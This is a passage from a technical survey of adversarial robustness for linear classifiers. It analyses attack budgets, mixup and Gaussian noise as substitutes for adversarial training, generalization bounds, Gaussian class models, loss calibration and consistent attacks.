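For max-norm attacks, Li and colleagues' bound implies that the distance between the unit directions falls like 1/√(ln t), but only for step sizes exponentially small in √d. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* allows any constant step size and improves the rate to (ln ln t)/ln t. The two-point example above shows that this rate is the best possible. Convergence is still slow, since the formula gives a distance of about 0.19 after a million steps.

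The same paper finds that, under max-norm attacks, the worst-case loss on any one data set eventually falls roughly like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but no rate holds for all data sets. For every number of steps T above 64/ε, there is a separable data set on which the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. On this data set, the loss also rises infinitely often.

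The construction uses a single example with one large feature and 16T⁴ tiny ones. The l1 norm has a corner wherever any weight is zero, so the weights on the tiny features keep jumping across zero, and their combined effect outweighs progress on the large feature. At ε = 0.25, the smallest such example has about 70 billion features, so the theorem limits what one can prove but does not predict what happens on ordinary data. The proof relies on measuring perturbations in the max norm. For l2 attacks, the loss uses the l2 norm of the weights, whose only corner is at w = 0, and Li and colleagues show that the weights stay away from that point after the first step.

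### Choosing the attack budget

We cannot choose ε by minimizing the training loss J, because J increases with ε at any non-zero weights and so is always lowest at ε = 0. The budget has to be based on a judgement of how far an attacker or a measuring instrument might perturb the inputs. Classifiers trained with different budgets should be compared by their robust error on held-out data at the same evaluation budget, because a lower worst-case loss does not always mean fewer robust errors.

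Xu and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate a budget from the size of natural disturbances. One way is to split the sample in half, treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and measure how far and in which directions the points moved. If the distribution of the total disturbance is known, its mean or a high quantile can serve as the shared budget c. These methods set the coefficient of the outside penalty. A per-example budget ε has to be estimated from the size of individual disturbances instead, for example as a high quantile of the measurement error.

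Selvi and colleagues choose the Wasserstein radius λ for the combined objective by cross-validation, on a grid that includes the rule-of-thumb value of about 1/√n. Radii that formally guarantee that the Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution shrink only like n^(−1/d). With ten features (d = 10), halving such a radius takes about a thousand times as much data.

Galloway and colleagues argue that ε should decrease during training and depend on how far each example is from its class mean, rather than stay constant. Fixed individual budgets εᵢ would keep the objective convex, but they imply an attacker limited to smaller perturbations on some inputs than on others, and that assumption needs its own justification.

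Several signs suggest that ε is too large:

- Many examples have a neighbour of the opposite class less than 2ε away. The two balls then overlap, and no classifier, linear or not, can be right throughout both. A few such pairs may only be label errors.
- The budget is close to half the distance between the class means, where the best weights become zero.
- The average worst-case loss settles near that of a constant prediction, which is ln 2 for balanced classes, and the predicted probabilities barely vary between inputs.
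- Clean training error rises sharply when ε increases slightly.

Galloway and colleagues reached this limit when they raised ε to 0.5 on the digits and training failed, which they attribute to overlapping class centres. For a max-norm attack, zero weights become optimal once ε reaches half the largest difference between the class means on any single pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this threshold is at most 0.5, so zero weights are optimal at ε = 0.5 for any set of images.

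## Mixup and random noise as indirect ways to lower the loss

Training a neural network on the worst-case loss requires attacking every example at every step. Mixup and random noise need much less computation, because they change the training inputs at random instead of searching for a harmful perturbation. Zhang and colleagues argue that mixup also lowers the adversarial loss. For a linear classifier, we can check how far this is true.

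*mixup* (2017) introduced the method, which draws two training examples and a random weight λ between 0 and 1, then trains on the input λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ with the label λtᵢ + (1 − λ)tⱼ, where t is the 0/1 label. The weight usually comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is uniform for α = 1 and concentrated near 0 and 1 when α is small. For example, mixing the point from the worked example with a negative example at (−0.4, −0.2), using λ = 0.75, gives the input (0.2, 0.1) and the label 0.75.

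### Expanding the mixup loss

The adversarial loss has no mixed labels, but mixup can be rewritten without them because the logistic loss ln(1 + e^s) − ts is linear in the label t. Training on the label λtᵢ + (1 − λ)tⱼ gives the same average loss as using tᵢ with probability λ and tⱼ with probability 1 − λ. So mixup is equivalent to keeping each example's own label and moving its input part of the way towards a random training input z.

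From here on, let λ be the weight on the input whose label survives. Large weights are more likely to survive, so this λ has a different distribution from the original one. Let k be the average of 1 − λ, which measures how far mixup pulls an input on average. For Beta(α, α),

k = α/(2α + 1),

which is 1/3 for α = 1 and 1/7 for α = 0.2. It approaches 1/2 as α grows but never gets there.

Zhang and colleagues expand the loss to second order in 1 − λ. For a linear classifier with no intercept, and training inputs that average to zero, the result is the average over the training points of

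clean loss + kqm + k₂v(m² + V)/2,

where k₂ is the average of (1 − λ)² and V is the average squared score over the training set. The residual q appears because the pull towards the average input lowers the margin by km on average. The uncertainty v appears because the pull varies, both in its strength and in the choice of z.

The truncated expansion of the worst-case loss is the clean loss + qr + vr²/2. If r = km, the residual terms are equal, and the uncertainty term of the mixup loss is at least as large as the adversarial one because k₂ ≥ k² and V ≥ 0. This comparison is the core of the paper's Theorem 3.1.

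The theorem requires weights that give every training point a margin of at least zero. For a misclassified point, m is negative and so is kqm. Mixing pulls such a point back towards the boundary, which lowers its loss, while an adversary would push it further away. If the worked point had the label −1, the residual term at α = 1 would be 0.8808 × (−2)/3 = −0.587. Zhang and colleagues defend the condition by noting that training often reaches zero errors in practice. This is reasonable for large networks, but linear classifiers often can't fit their training data perfectly.

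### The missing assumption about centring

The proof of Theorem 3.1 in the appendix substitutes zero for the mean of z, which assumes that the training inputs average to zero. The theorem's statement omits this assumption.

The theorem is false without the centring assumption. If the training set contains only the worked point, mixup can only mix that point with itself, so the mixup loss equals the clean loss, 0.1269. According to the theorem, it should be at least 0.2297. *Noisy Feature Mixup* (Lim, Erichson and colleagues, 2021) extends the theorem and lists centring among its assumptions.

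One can always subtract the mean from the inputs, but the boundary of a classifier without an intercept must then pass through the mean of the data. If most examples are positive, the mean may lie well inside the positive class. Adding an intercept avoids this, but mixing then pulls each score towards the average score s̄ instead of towards zero, so km becomes k(m − ys̄).

With s̄ = 1 and α = 1, a positive example with margin 2 gets r = 0.33, half what it had before. A positive example with margin 0.5 gets a negative r, so mixing on average moves it away from the boundary. A negative example with margin 0.4 gets r = 0.47, which exceeds its margin and puts it past the boundary. So on unbalanced data, mixup acts like a stronger attack on the rare class and a weaker one, or none, on the common class.

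### What the theorem bounds

Theorem 3.1 bounds only the truncated expansion, which underestimates the true worst-case loss for correctly classified points. At the worked point with α = 1, the implied score budget is r = 2/3, the truncated expansion is 0.2297 and the true worst-case loss is 0.2340, a gap of less than 2%. The theorem's implied budgets are small compared with the margin, and at moderate margins the truncated expansion is accurate for such budgets.

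The gap matters for confident models. The next table uses a training set of two points, the worked point and its mirror image (−0.4, −0.2) with label −1. They average to zero and have equal margins. All losses are for α = 1 and r = m/3.

| Weights | Margin | Truncated expansion | True worst-case loss | Quadratic mixup loss | Full mixup loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 2 | 0.2297 | 0.2340 | 0.2764 | 0.3197 |
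| (7.5, 10) | 5 | 0.0271 | 0.0351 | 0.0456 | 0.2933 |
| (15, 20) | 10 | 0.00045 | 0.00127 | 0.00095 | 0.4578 |

In the last row, the quadratic mixup loss is below the true worst-case loss. On this data set, this happens at margins above about 8.

The full mixup loss is above the true worst-case loss in every row, and Jensen's inequality explains why. The full mixup loss is the average of the logistic loss at λxᵢ + (1 − λ)z with the label yᵢ. For centred data, the average of these mixed inputs is (1 − k)xᵢ. Since the logistic loss is convex in the input, its average is at least its value at the average input:

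mixup loss at point i ≥ ln(1 + e^(−(1 − k)m)).

The right-hand side is the exact worst-case loss at r = km. So for a linear classifier, the conclusion Zhang and colleagues wanted holds without a Taylor expansion or remainder, under the same conditions on the margins and the centring.

The quadratic approximation also fails to show that mixup limits the size of the weights. The quadratic loss falls towards zero as the margin grows, so minimising it on this data set would make the weights grow without bound. The full loss is lowest at a margin of about 3.5 and then rises, because a very confident model incurs a large loss on mixtures about halfway between the two points. Their labels are near 1/2, but the model predicts values close to 0 or 1.

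### How large is the implied radius?

Zhang and colleagues write the attack radius for point i as

k × |cos(w, xᵢ)| × c√d,

where cos(w, xᵢ) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input, and c√d is a length that no training input falls below. Without an intercept, |cos(w, xᵢ)| × ‖xᵢ‖₂ is the distance from xᵢ to the boundary. The radius is therefore at most k times that distance. For the worked point with α = 1 it is 0.133, a third of 0.4. If a single radius has to cover all the training points, it is at most k times the smallest distance in the training set.

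Since k is below 1/2, the radius is less than half the distance to the boundary, so no attack within it can change the prediction, with or without mixup. The theorem is about how much loss an unsuccessful attack can cause and implies nothing about the robust error rate.

The radius also depends on the weights, so a low mixup loss does not guarantee a large radius. On the two-point training set, the weights (3, 4) and (−45, 100) both give each point a margin of 2. Every mixture of the two points has the same score under both sets of weights, so the mixup loss is 0.3197 for both. But the boundary is 0.4 away from each point for (3, 4) and 0.018 away for (−45, 100).

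Gradient descent from zero weights would not find (−45, 100), because every gradient points along the line through the two points. The mixup loss does not rule out these weights, since mixed points stay on that line, but the worst-case loss with a fixed budget does, because it depends on ‖w‖₂. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), which mixes a network's hidden layers as well as its inputs, notes that its own method also covers only the directions between data points, so one should not expect robustness to attacks in every direction.

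### The experiments on the approximation and the cosine

Zhang and colleagues tested their approximation on the two-moons data, a toy set of two interleaved half circles. They trained one model on the mixup loss and another on its quadratic approximation. The two loss curves were close during training, for both logistic regression and a two-layer ReLU network. They also found good agreement between the truncated expansion and the true adversarial loss at an l2 budget of 0.5.

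This is fair evidence for models with moderate margins. But no straight line separates the two moons, so the logistic regression cannot reach the large margins at which the approximation fails or satisfy the theorem's condition of zero training errors.

The smallest cosine in the training set determines the common radius, and one point near the boundary is enough to make it tiny. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random points in ten dimensions, labelled them with a random linear rule, and trained linear models and ReLU networks on them. For the network, the relevant cosine is between the input and the gradient of the score. Its smallest value rose from 2.27 × 10⁻⁵ before training to 6.11 × 10⁻² afterwards, and for several points the cosine ended above 0.8.

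The relative rise is large, but the final value is still small. Inputs in this experiment typically have a length of about √10 ≈ 3.2, so with α = 1 the radius is about 0.06, or 2% of the input's length.

They explain the rise by noting that the logistic loss keeps pushing scores up after training accuracy reaches 100%, and that the score is the product of the gradient norm, the input length and the cosine. But scores can rise without the cosine growing, since doubling the weights of a linear model doubles every score and leaves every cosine unchanged.

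The smallest cosine may also shrink as the training set grows, because more points land near the boundary. Another theorem replaces it with a constant independent of the sample size. It assumes that a positive fraction of inputs have a cosine above some fixed threshold for every set of weights that training might return. The constant applies to the average loss over the data set, so it gives no guarantee for a particular point.

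### ReLU networks

Zhang and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks without intercepts, which are linear near almost every input and satisfy f(x) = ∇f(x)·x there. The same theorem holds with w replaced by the gradient ∇f(xᵢ) at each training point, and the radius is at most k|f(xᵢ)|/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂.

For a linear classifier that ratio is the distance to the boundary. For a network it is the distance only if the linear region extends far enough. Consider the score

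f(x) = x₁ − 100 max(0, x₂)

at the point (1, −0.01) with label +1. The score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the formula puts the boundary at a distance of 1 and the mixup radius at 1/3 for α = 1. But raising x₂ by 0.02 brings the score to zero. The expansion uses only the gradient at the training point, so it misses the steep region that starts 0.01 away.

Jensen's inequality cannot fix the theorem here, because the loss of a network is not convex in its input. For networks, Theorem 3.3 (the ReLU version) is therefore about two approximations, and the true worst-case loss can be far above both.

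### Random noise penalises only the uncertainty

Another cheap method is to add Gaussian noise to the training inputs. If the noise has standard deviation τ in every coordinate, it changes the score by a normal variable with standard deviation ρ = τ‖w‖₂. As with any zero-mean noise, the residual term averages out, so for small ρ

average loss under noise ≈ clean loss + vρ²/2.

The table compares the noise penalty with the true increase in loss from an attack, at ρ = 1 and r = 1.

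| Margin | Added by noise | Added by the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0114 |
| 2 | 0.0525 | 0.1863 |
| −2 | 0.0525 | 0.9217 |
| −5 | 0.0033 | 0.9958 |

On average, symmetric noise adds the same amount to the loss on a confident mistake as to the loss on an equally confident correct answer. This holds for noise of any size, not just to second order, because the losses at margins m and −m differ by m, and averaging over symmetric noise does not change a linear function.

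For confident errors, then, noise training adds almost no penalty, while the attack adds nearly the full score budget to the loss. Noise even slightly weakens the correction for a wrong prediction, because some noisy copies land nearer the correct side. At a margin of −2, the clean loss falls at a rate of 0.88 as the margin rises, compared with about 0.84 under noise with ρ = 1 and 0.95 under an attack with r = 1.

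For noise of a fixed length, the penalty also shrinks as the dimension grows. A noise vector in d dimensions has a typical length of τ√d, so it matches the attack budget ε when τ = ε/√d. The noise penalty is then vr²/(2d), which is the adversarial uncertainty term divided by d.

Unlike mixup, random noise perturbs the input in every direction. Mixup on the two-point data does not distinguish the weights (3, 4) from (−45, 100), but with noise at τ = 0.2, the average loss at the worked point is about 0.18 for (3, 4) and about 7.8 for (−45, 100).

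The quadratic formula fails for large ρ. With weights (30, 40) and τ = 0.2, it gives a penalty of 0.0000001. The true increase in loss is about 0.09, because roughly one noisy copy in 44 crosses the boundary and has a large loss.

The squared loss separates the two methods more sharply. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, show that noise adds exactly τ²‖w‖₂² to it, which is ridge regression. Mixup, for a linear model with an intercept, turns the average squared loss into

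(1 − k) × clean loss + k × (average error)²,

where the errors y − s keep their signs. The best intercept makes the average error zero, so the weights that minimise the clean loss also minimise the mixup loss. Mixup therefore does nothing for a linear classifier trained with the squared loss, however fragile the classifier is. Hanselle and colleagues also prove that this equivalence can fail for the logistic loss, by giving a data set on which mixup changes the solution.

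### Combining mixup with noise

*Noisy Feature Mixup* picks a random layer of the network, mixes two examples' representations there, and adds noise to the mixture. The noise has an additive part and a part that scales with each feature.

Lim and colleagues expand the resulting loss into the terms from mixup plus separate terms for the noise. The additive noise contributes the uncertainty times the variance of the change in the score, and the residual times the curvature of the score, which is zero when the score is linear. For linear least squares, Hanselle and colleagues show that adding noise after mixing is the same as using noise alone with 1/(1 − k) times the variance, or 1.5 times for α = 1.

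The robustness theorem for Noisy Feature Mixup gives a lower bound made up of the true worst-case loss and a remainder of unspecified sign. Having the true worst-case loss in the bound makes the theorem look stronger than Theorem 3.1, but the remainder is negligible only when the noise and the mixing are both small. The mixing is not small at α = 1, where mixup moves an input a third of the way to another one on average.

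On CIFAR-10 test images with added white noise of standard deviation 0.3, accuracy was 56.3% with ordinary training, 71.8% with mixup, 71.2% with noise training, and 83.0% with Noisy Feature Mixup. The benefit was smaller against adversarial attacks, which Lim and colleagues generated with seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a method that takes repeated small gradient steps. Mixup and Manifold Mixup did not substantially improve robustness to these attacks. Noisy Feature Mixup did, but adversarially trained models were even more robust, though less accurate on clean images.

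### Mixup under strong attacks

Much of mixup's reputation for robustness comes from tests against FGSM, an attack that takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign. Zhang and colleagues tested only FGSM, on 1,000 images of house numbers, and they say their analysis suggests robustness to small attacks, which tend to be single-step. In the original *mixup* experiments on ImageNet, the mixup model was 2.7 times more robust to FGSM than the ordinary model, but neither withstood the iterative version of the attack.

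The results in *Manifold Mixup* show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy under FGSM from 36.3% to 71.5%, above the 56.1% listed for adversarial training with seven-step PGD, but it brought no significant gain against PGD. When a method that takes little compute beats adversarial training on a weak attack but doesn't help against a strong one, the likely cause is gradient masking, where the gradients become less useful to the attacker but the harmful inputs still exist.

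More recent results are mixed at best. *AGVBench* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 augmentation methods for recognising people by their veins. It attacked the models using ten-step PGD with a max-norm budget of 0.2/255, 40 times smaller than the usual 8/255. The table gives the percentage accuracy under this attack for all seven networks on one palm-vein data set.

| Network | No augmentation | Mixup | Noise |
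|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.45 | 4.87 | 49.55 |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.68 | 12.33 | 48.07 |
| AMPVNet | 15.93 | 3.45 | 10.47 |
| StarLKNet-S | 6.73 | 7.22 | 49.52 |
| ViT-S | 0.48 | 5.23 | 9.77 |
| Swin-T | 0.00 | 0.02 | 4.23 |
| FVRASNet | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Mixup made the three most robust networks much less robust, although it raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 from 85.55% to 93.90%. It helped only networks that had little robustness to begin with. Random noise did better than mixup on six of the seven networks.

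The benchmark's explanation is that soft labels blur the boundaries between classes. This is hard to accept because label smoothing also uses soft labels and had 70.37% accuracy on ResNet-18 under the same attack. A better explanation may be that mixup does not constrain the directions in which the data vary little, but the benchmark does not test this.

Newer mixing methods do not clearly fix the problem. *S²-FracMix* (2026) reports error rates between 72.5% and 88.4% for six of them under FGSM alone.

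Zhang and colleagues suggest combining mixup with adversarial training to resist stronger attacks. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) tested an earlier version of this combination. On a ResNet-18, its accuracy fell from 42.60% under ten PGD steps to 38.49% under 1,000, while the accuracy of the paper's own method, which adapts the attack budget to each example, fell only from 43.08% to 41.16%. On a wider network, the combination's accuracy fell further, from 45.01% to 36.44%. By contrast, *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (2021) reports significant gains from combining mixup with PGD training. It tested against a set of strong attacks, including a gradient-free one that is harder to fool by masking gradients.

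## What a low worst-case loss says about new data

A certificate covers a ball around one input and gives no information about inputs outside that ball. A classifier can therefore have a large certified radius at every training point and still be useless on new data.

Suppose 100 training inputs of length 10 in 1,000 dimensions are all perpendicular to one another, and their labels are coin flips. The weights w = Σ yᵢxᵢ give every training point a margin of 100. The norm of w is also 100, so every training point is at distance 1 from the boundary, and certificates up to that radius are all correct. The labels of new inputs are coin flips too, so the error rate on them is 50%.

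Trained neural networks have a milder form of this problem. Yin and colleagues mention a network that reached about 96% accuracy under attack on its CIFAR-10 training images and 47% on test images.

For a linear classifier, the simplest remedy is to compute the robust error on held-out data with the exact formula. Each held-out point counts as 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 1,000 points, the probability that the true robust error exceeds the measured one by more than 3.9 percentage points is at most 5%. The held-out points must come from the same distribution as future data and must play no part in choosing w. Theory is useful instead for finding out how much harder an attack makes it to learn from a limited sample.

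### Rademacher complexity and the cost of an l2 attack

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. For linear classifiers with no intercept and ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, we give each of the n training points a random sign zᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the w that maximises the average of zᵢmᵢ. The complexity is the expected value of this maximum over the random signs.

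To bound the robust error, we also need a loss between 0 and 1. The ramp loss is 1 for margins up to zero and falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of ρ. A standard theorem, which Yin and colleagues apply to attacked losses, then gives, with probability at least 95% and for every w in the class at once,

robust error on new data ≤ average attacked ramp loss + (2/ρ) × complexity of the attacked margins + 3√(ln 40/(2n)).

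The attack's contribution to the complexity takes four steps.

1. The attacked margin is mᵢ − ε‖w‖₂. The average of zᵢ times this margin splits into the clean average and −ε‖w‖₂z̄, where z̄ is the average of the signs.
2. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so the attack adds at most ε times the expected maximum of −z̄‖w‖₂.
3. If z̄ is positive, the maximum is 0, at w = 0. If z̄ is negative, it is W|z̄|, at ‖w‖₂ = W. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected maximum is half of W times the expected |z̄|.
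4. The expected |z̄| is at most the square root of the expected z̄², which is 1/√n.

The extra cost is therefore at most

εW/(2√n),

and the number of features d does not appear in it. Awasthi and colleagues prove this bound and a matching lower one. Under attack, the complexity is never below the clean complexity, and never below εW/(2√(2n)).

If every input has norm at most M, the clean complexity is at most WM/√n, and the attack adds about ε/(2M) times that amount. For W = 5, M = 1, ε = 0.2 and 10,000 examples, the clean part is at most 0.05 and the attack adds at most 0.005. With ρ = 1, the robust error on new data is at most 15 percentage points above the average attacked ramp loss, and only one of those points comes from the complexity the attack adds.

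This small increase arises only because ‖w‖₂ can vary within the class. If every classifier had a norm of exactly W, the attack would subtract the same εW from every margin, and that term would average to zero over the random signs. This fits with a result by Cullina and colleagues, cited by Yin and colleagues, that attacks do not increase linear classifiers' VC dimension, an older measure of complexity. An l2 attack raises the bound mostly by increasing the training loss, because fewer training points have margins above r + ρ.

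The bound depends on W and ρ only through the ratio W/ρ, so it can also be stated in terms of distances. If every training point is at least ε + g from the boundary, for some g chosen before seeing the data, then setting W = 1 and ρ = g makes the training loss zero and the complexity term (2M + ε)/(g√n). In the coin-flip example with ε = 0, the complexity term is 20/(1 × 10) = 2, or an error rate of 200%, so the bound rightly guarantees nothing even though the training certificates look excellent.

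### Max-norm attacks and the number of features

For other combinations of norms, the added term can depend on the dimension. Awasthi and colleagues multiply εW/(2√n) by a factor that depends on which norm measures the attack and which norm W limits.

| W limits | Factor for an l2 attack | Factor for a max-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| l1 norm of w | 1 | 1 |
| l2 norm of w | 1 | √d |
| largest absolute weight | √d | d |

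Yin and colleagues had already proved the bounds in the max-norm column, but with a constant twice as large. They also proved a lower bound of the same order. For 28 × 28 pixel images and a limit on the l2 norm, the factor is 28.

Part of this difference reflects the size of the max-norm box, because an l2 attack with a budget of ε√d, which just covers the box, would add just as much. Limiting the l1 norm of the weights removes the √d factor, and in experiments on handwritten digits, Yin and colleagues found that an l1 penalty reduced the gap between training and test error under attack. But if the classifier needs many weights of similar size, the limit W has to grow by a factor of up to √d, so the l1 limit helps only when a few features are enough.

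The lower bounds apply to the whole class of classifiers, and the one that training picks may generalise much better. The bounds show that this method of proof cannot avoid the factor, but not that adversarial training must be affected by it.

### Two Gaussian classes

In a simple model of the data, we can compute the robust error on new inputs exactly. Let the two classes be equally common, with means μ and −μ, and let every feature have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (here a number, not the sigmoid function). For a classifier without an intercept, the distance m/‖w‖₂ is then Gaussian with mean ‖μ‖₂ cos θ and standard deviation σ, where θ is the angle between w and μ. An attack succeeds if this distance is at most ε, so

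robust error = Φ(−(‖μ‖₂ cos θ − ε)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The error is lowest at θ = 0 for every ε, so the same direction is best with and without an attack. With ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and σ = 1, the lowest possible error is Φ(−2) = 2.3% without an attack and Φ(−1.5) = 6.7% with ε = 0.5.

No other classifier, linear or not, does better. Dobriban and colleagues prove this for ε < ‖μ‖₂. An attack expands a classifier's error region by ε in every direction, and among all regions with the same probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when expanded this way. A neural network trained on unlimited data would still have a robust error of at least 6.7%.

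Adversarial training changes only the length of the weight vector in this model. With unlimited data, ordinary logistic regression gives the weights 2μ/σ², which have a norm of 4. Minimising the worst-case loss gives weights in the same direction, with a norm of 2(‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ² = 3.

With limited data, the direction is only an estimate. The simplest estimate sets w to the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set. The average signed distance of the training points from the boundary then equals the norm of w, which is typically about √(‖μ‖₂² + σ²d/n). On new data, the average signed distance is ‖μ‖₂ cos θ, which is smaller. The table gives typical values for d = 100 and ε = 0.5.

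| Training examples | Average distance, training | Average distance, new data | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 7.9% | 18.0% |
| 100 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| unlimited | 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% |

With 25 training examples, the training points are twice as far from the boundary as new points. Classifiers trained on fewer examples look more robust on their training sets.

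The best direction stays the same under attack only because the noise is equal in all directions. Suppose instead that two features have class means ±(2, 0.5) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The best clean classifier relies almost entirely on the second feature, with weights proportional to (2, 50), and makes fewer than one error in ten million. At ε = 0.5 its robust error is 23%, because the attack can cancel the second feature's whole signal. A classifier that uses only the first feature has a clean error of 2.3% and a robust error of 6.7%.

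### Unequal classes

If one class is more common, the best boundary moves away from the centre towards the rarer class. Dobriban and colleagues show that an attack pushes it further. When a fraction π of the data is positive, the best robust classifier predicts +1 if

x·μ/‖μ‖₂ > σ² ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(‖μ‖₂ − ε)).

The direction is still μ, but the threshold depends on ε. Their illustration uses ‖μ‖₂ = 1, σ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, for which the formulas give these errors:

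| Classifier | Threshold | Clean error | Robust error | Clean error on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without attack | 0.693 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Best under attack | 1.386 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |

Under attack, the best clean classifier does worse than always predicting the common class, which gives an error of 20%. The robust classifier does better than both, mainly by predicting the common class for most examples of the rare class. A single robust error on unbalanced data may hide this, so the error for each class is worth reporting too.

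With three classes, a small change in the parameters can make the best robust classifier change form abruptly. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussian classes on a line, with 30% of the data in the middle class, and find that a classifier that never predicts the middle class can have a lower robust error than the best clean classifier.

### A limit from the distance between the class means

Real data are rarely Gaussian, but the class means still limit how far a linear boundary can be from the data. Fawzi and colleagues consider the average distance to the boundary, counting stable mistakes as well as correct predictions. For balanced classes, no intercept and inputs no longer than M, they prove that

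average distance ≤ ½ × distance between the class means + 2M × error rate.

The average signed distance to the decision boundary, counted as negative for misclassified points, is w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/(2‖w‖₂), which is at most half the distance between the class means. Using absolute distances instead adds twice the distance of each misclassified point, which raises the average by at most 2M. An accurate linear classifier therefore cannot be robust if the class means are close. Half the distance between the means is also the perturbation budget at which adversarial training sets all the weights to zero.

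They tested linear support vector machines on images scaled to length 1.

| | Digits, 4 or 5 | Photos, airplane or car |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance between class means | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Average distance to the boundary | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Average distance to the nearest image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Length of random noise that rarely changes the prediction | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Test error | 7.0% | 21.3% |

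The measured distances are close to half the distance between the means, but the theorem's limits are looser. With training errors of 4.8% and 14.5%, the limits are 0.24 and 0.35, even without an intercept.

A non-linear classifier can avoid this limit, but does not always do so. On the digits, a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel had an average distance of about 0.32 and a test error of 0.5%. On the photos, the average distance for the same kind of model was only 0.06.

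Fawzi and colleagues also give an example in which the limit for linear classifiers doesn't reflect how distinct the classes are. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and the vertical images are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but only by brightness. For 2 × 2 images, with the vertical ones brightened by 0.05 and the horizontal ones darkened by 0.05, a change of length 0.1 is enough to make it misclassify an image. A quadratic classifier that detects the line's direction withstands changes of length up to 0.71.

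### Calibration

Even with unlimited data, the classifier with the lowest average worst-case loss may not have the lowest robust error. Researchers study this gap through calibration, a condition on the loss at each individual input. Suppose an input has the label +1 with probability η and a classifier gives it the score s. The expected loss at that input is ηℓ(s) + (1 − η)ℓ(−s). The loss ℓ is calibrated if, whenever this expected loss is close to its minimum over the allowed classifiers, the expected error of interest is also close to its minimum.

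The logistic, hinge and squared losses are all calibrated for the ordinary error rate when the classifier can be any function. But Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) prove in *Corrigendum to: Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* that no convex loss of the margin is calibrated for robust error over linear classifiers with ‖w‖₂ = 1.

The proof uses an input whose two labels are equally likely, η = 1/2. If the score is beyond ±ε, the robust error is 1/2, because the prediction stays correct under attack for one of the two labels. If the score is within ±ε, the robust error is 1, because the attack succeeds for either label. A calibrated loss must therefore penalise small scores. But for any convex ℓ, ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s) is convex and symmetric, so it is lowest at s = 0, where the robust error is 1. For example, the expected logistic loss is 0.693 at s = 0 and 0.724 at s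 = 0.5.

The worst-case loss has the same problem. With ‖w‖₂ = 1, it is ℓ(m − ε), which is still a convex function of the margin m, so the theorem applies to it too. At ε = 0.2, the expected worst-case logistic loss is lower at s = 0 (0.798), where every attack succeeds, than at s = 0.5 (0.829).

Some losses that level off for very negative margins are calibrated, such as the shifted sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(m − β)) for any β > 0. In an illustration by Bao and colleagues with a perturbation budget of 0.1, 10.4% of the points lay within that distance of the boundary after minimising a shifted hinge loss, compared with 1.2% for a calibrated ramp loss. The hinge classifier made fewer errors without an attack. Training with the calibrated losses is no longer a convex problem.

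However, convex losses can be calibrated when the data has little label noise, meaning that η stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2 at every input (Massart's condition).

The theorem is limited evidence against the worst-case logistic loss, because it requires a loss to work for every possible η at every input, and real data may never contain the bad cases. Minimising the worst-case logistic loss gives the best robust direction under the Gaussian model, even though that model violates Massart's condition because η passes through 1/2 midway between the classes. Calibration also doesn't guarantee the lowest robust error. Bao and colleagues withdrew an earlier statement that it always does after others found a counterexample for restricted classes such as linear classifiers.

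### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

Robust error also counts perturbations that change an input's true class. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) excludes these by assuming that the true labels come from a linear rule with weights w*. It calls an attack consistent if the attack changes the prediction but not the true score w*·x, so δ must be perpendicular to w*.

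The adversary can then use only the part of w perpendicular to w*. If θ is the angle between the two vectors, the largest change it can make to the score falls from ε‖w‖₂ to ε‖w‖₂ sin θ. The robust error under consistent attacks with budget ε is therefore the ordinary robust error with budget ε sin θ, and a perfectly aligned classifier has no consistent attacks.

Suppose the true weights in the worked example are (1, 1), while the classifier still has weights (3, 4). The part of w perpendicular to (1, 1) has length 0.707, so the shortest consistent attack has length 2/0.707 = 2.83. It moves the input to (2.4, −1.8), where the true score is still 0.6.

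This definition requires more than keeping the true label. The usual shortest attack, of length 0.4, moves the point to (0.16, −0.12), where the true score has fallen to 0.04 but is still positive. The attack reaches the classifier's boundary and preserves the true class, but it is not consistent. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a lower bound on the error from label-preserving attacks, with the ordinary robust error as an upper bound.

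They then let the number of features and the number of examples grow together, with Gaussian inputs of length about 1. The probability that a consistent l2 attack exists at a random input is

2Φ(ε√d sin θ) − 1.

For a classifier at 60° to the true weights and a budget of 0.1, this is 22% with 10 features, 61% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. In their analysis of a trained classifier, flipping half of the labels takes a budget of about 1/√d. The scale is the same in the Gaussian model above, where ε stays fixed while the inputs have a length of about σ√d.

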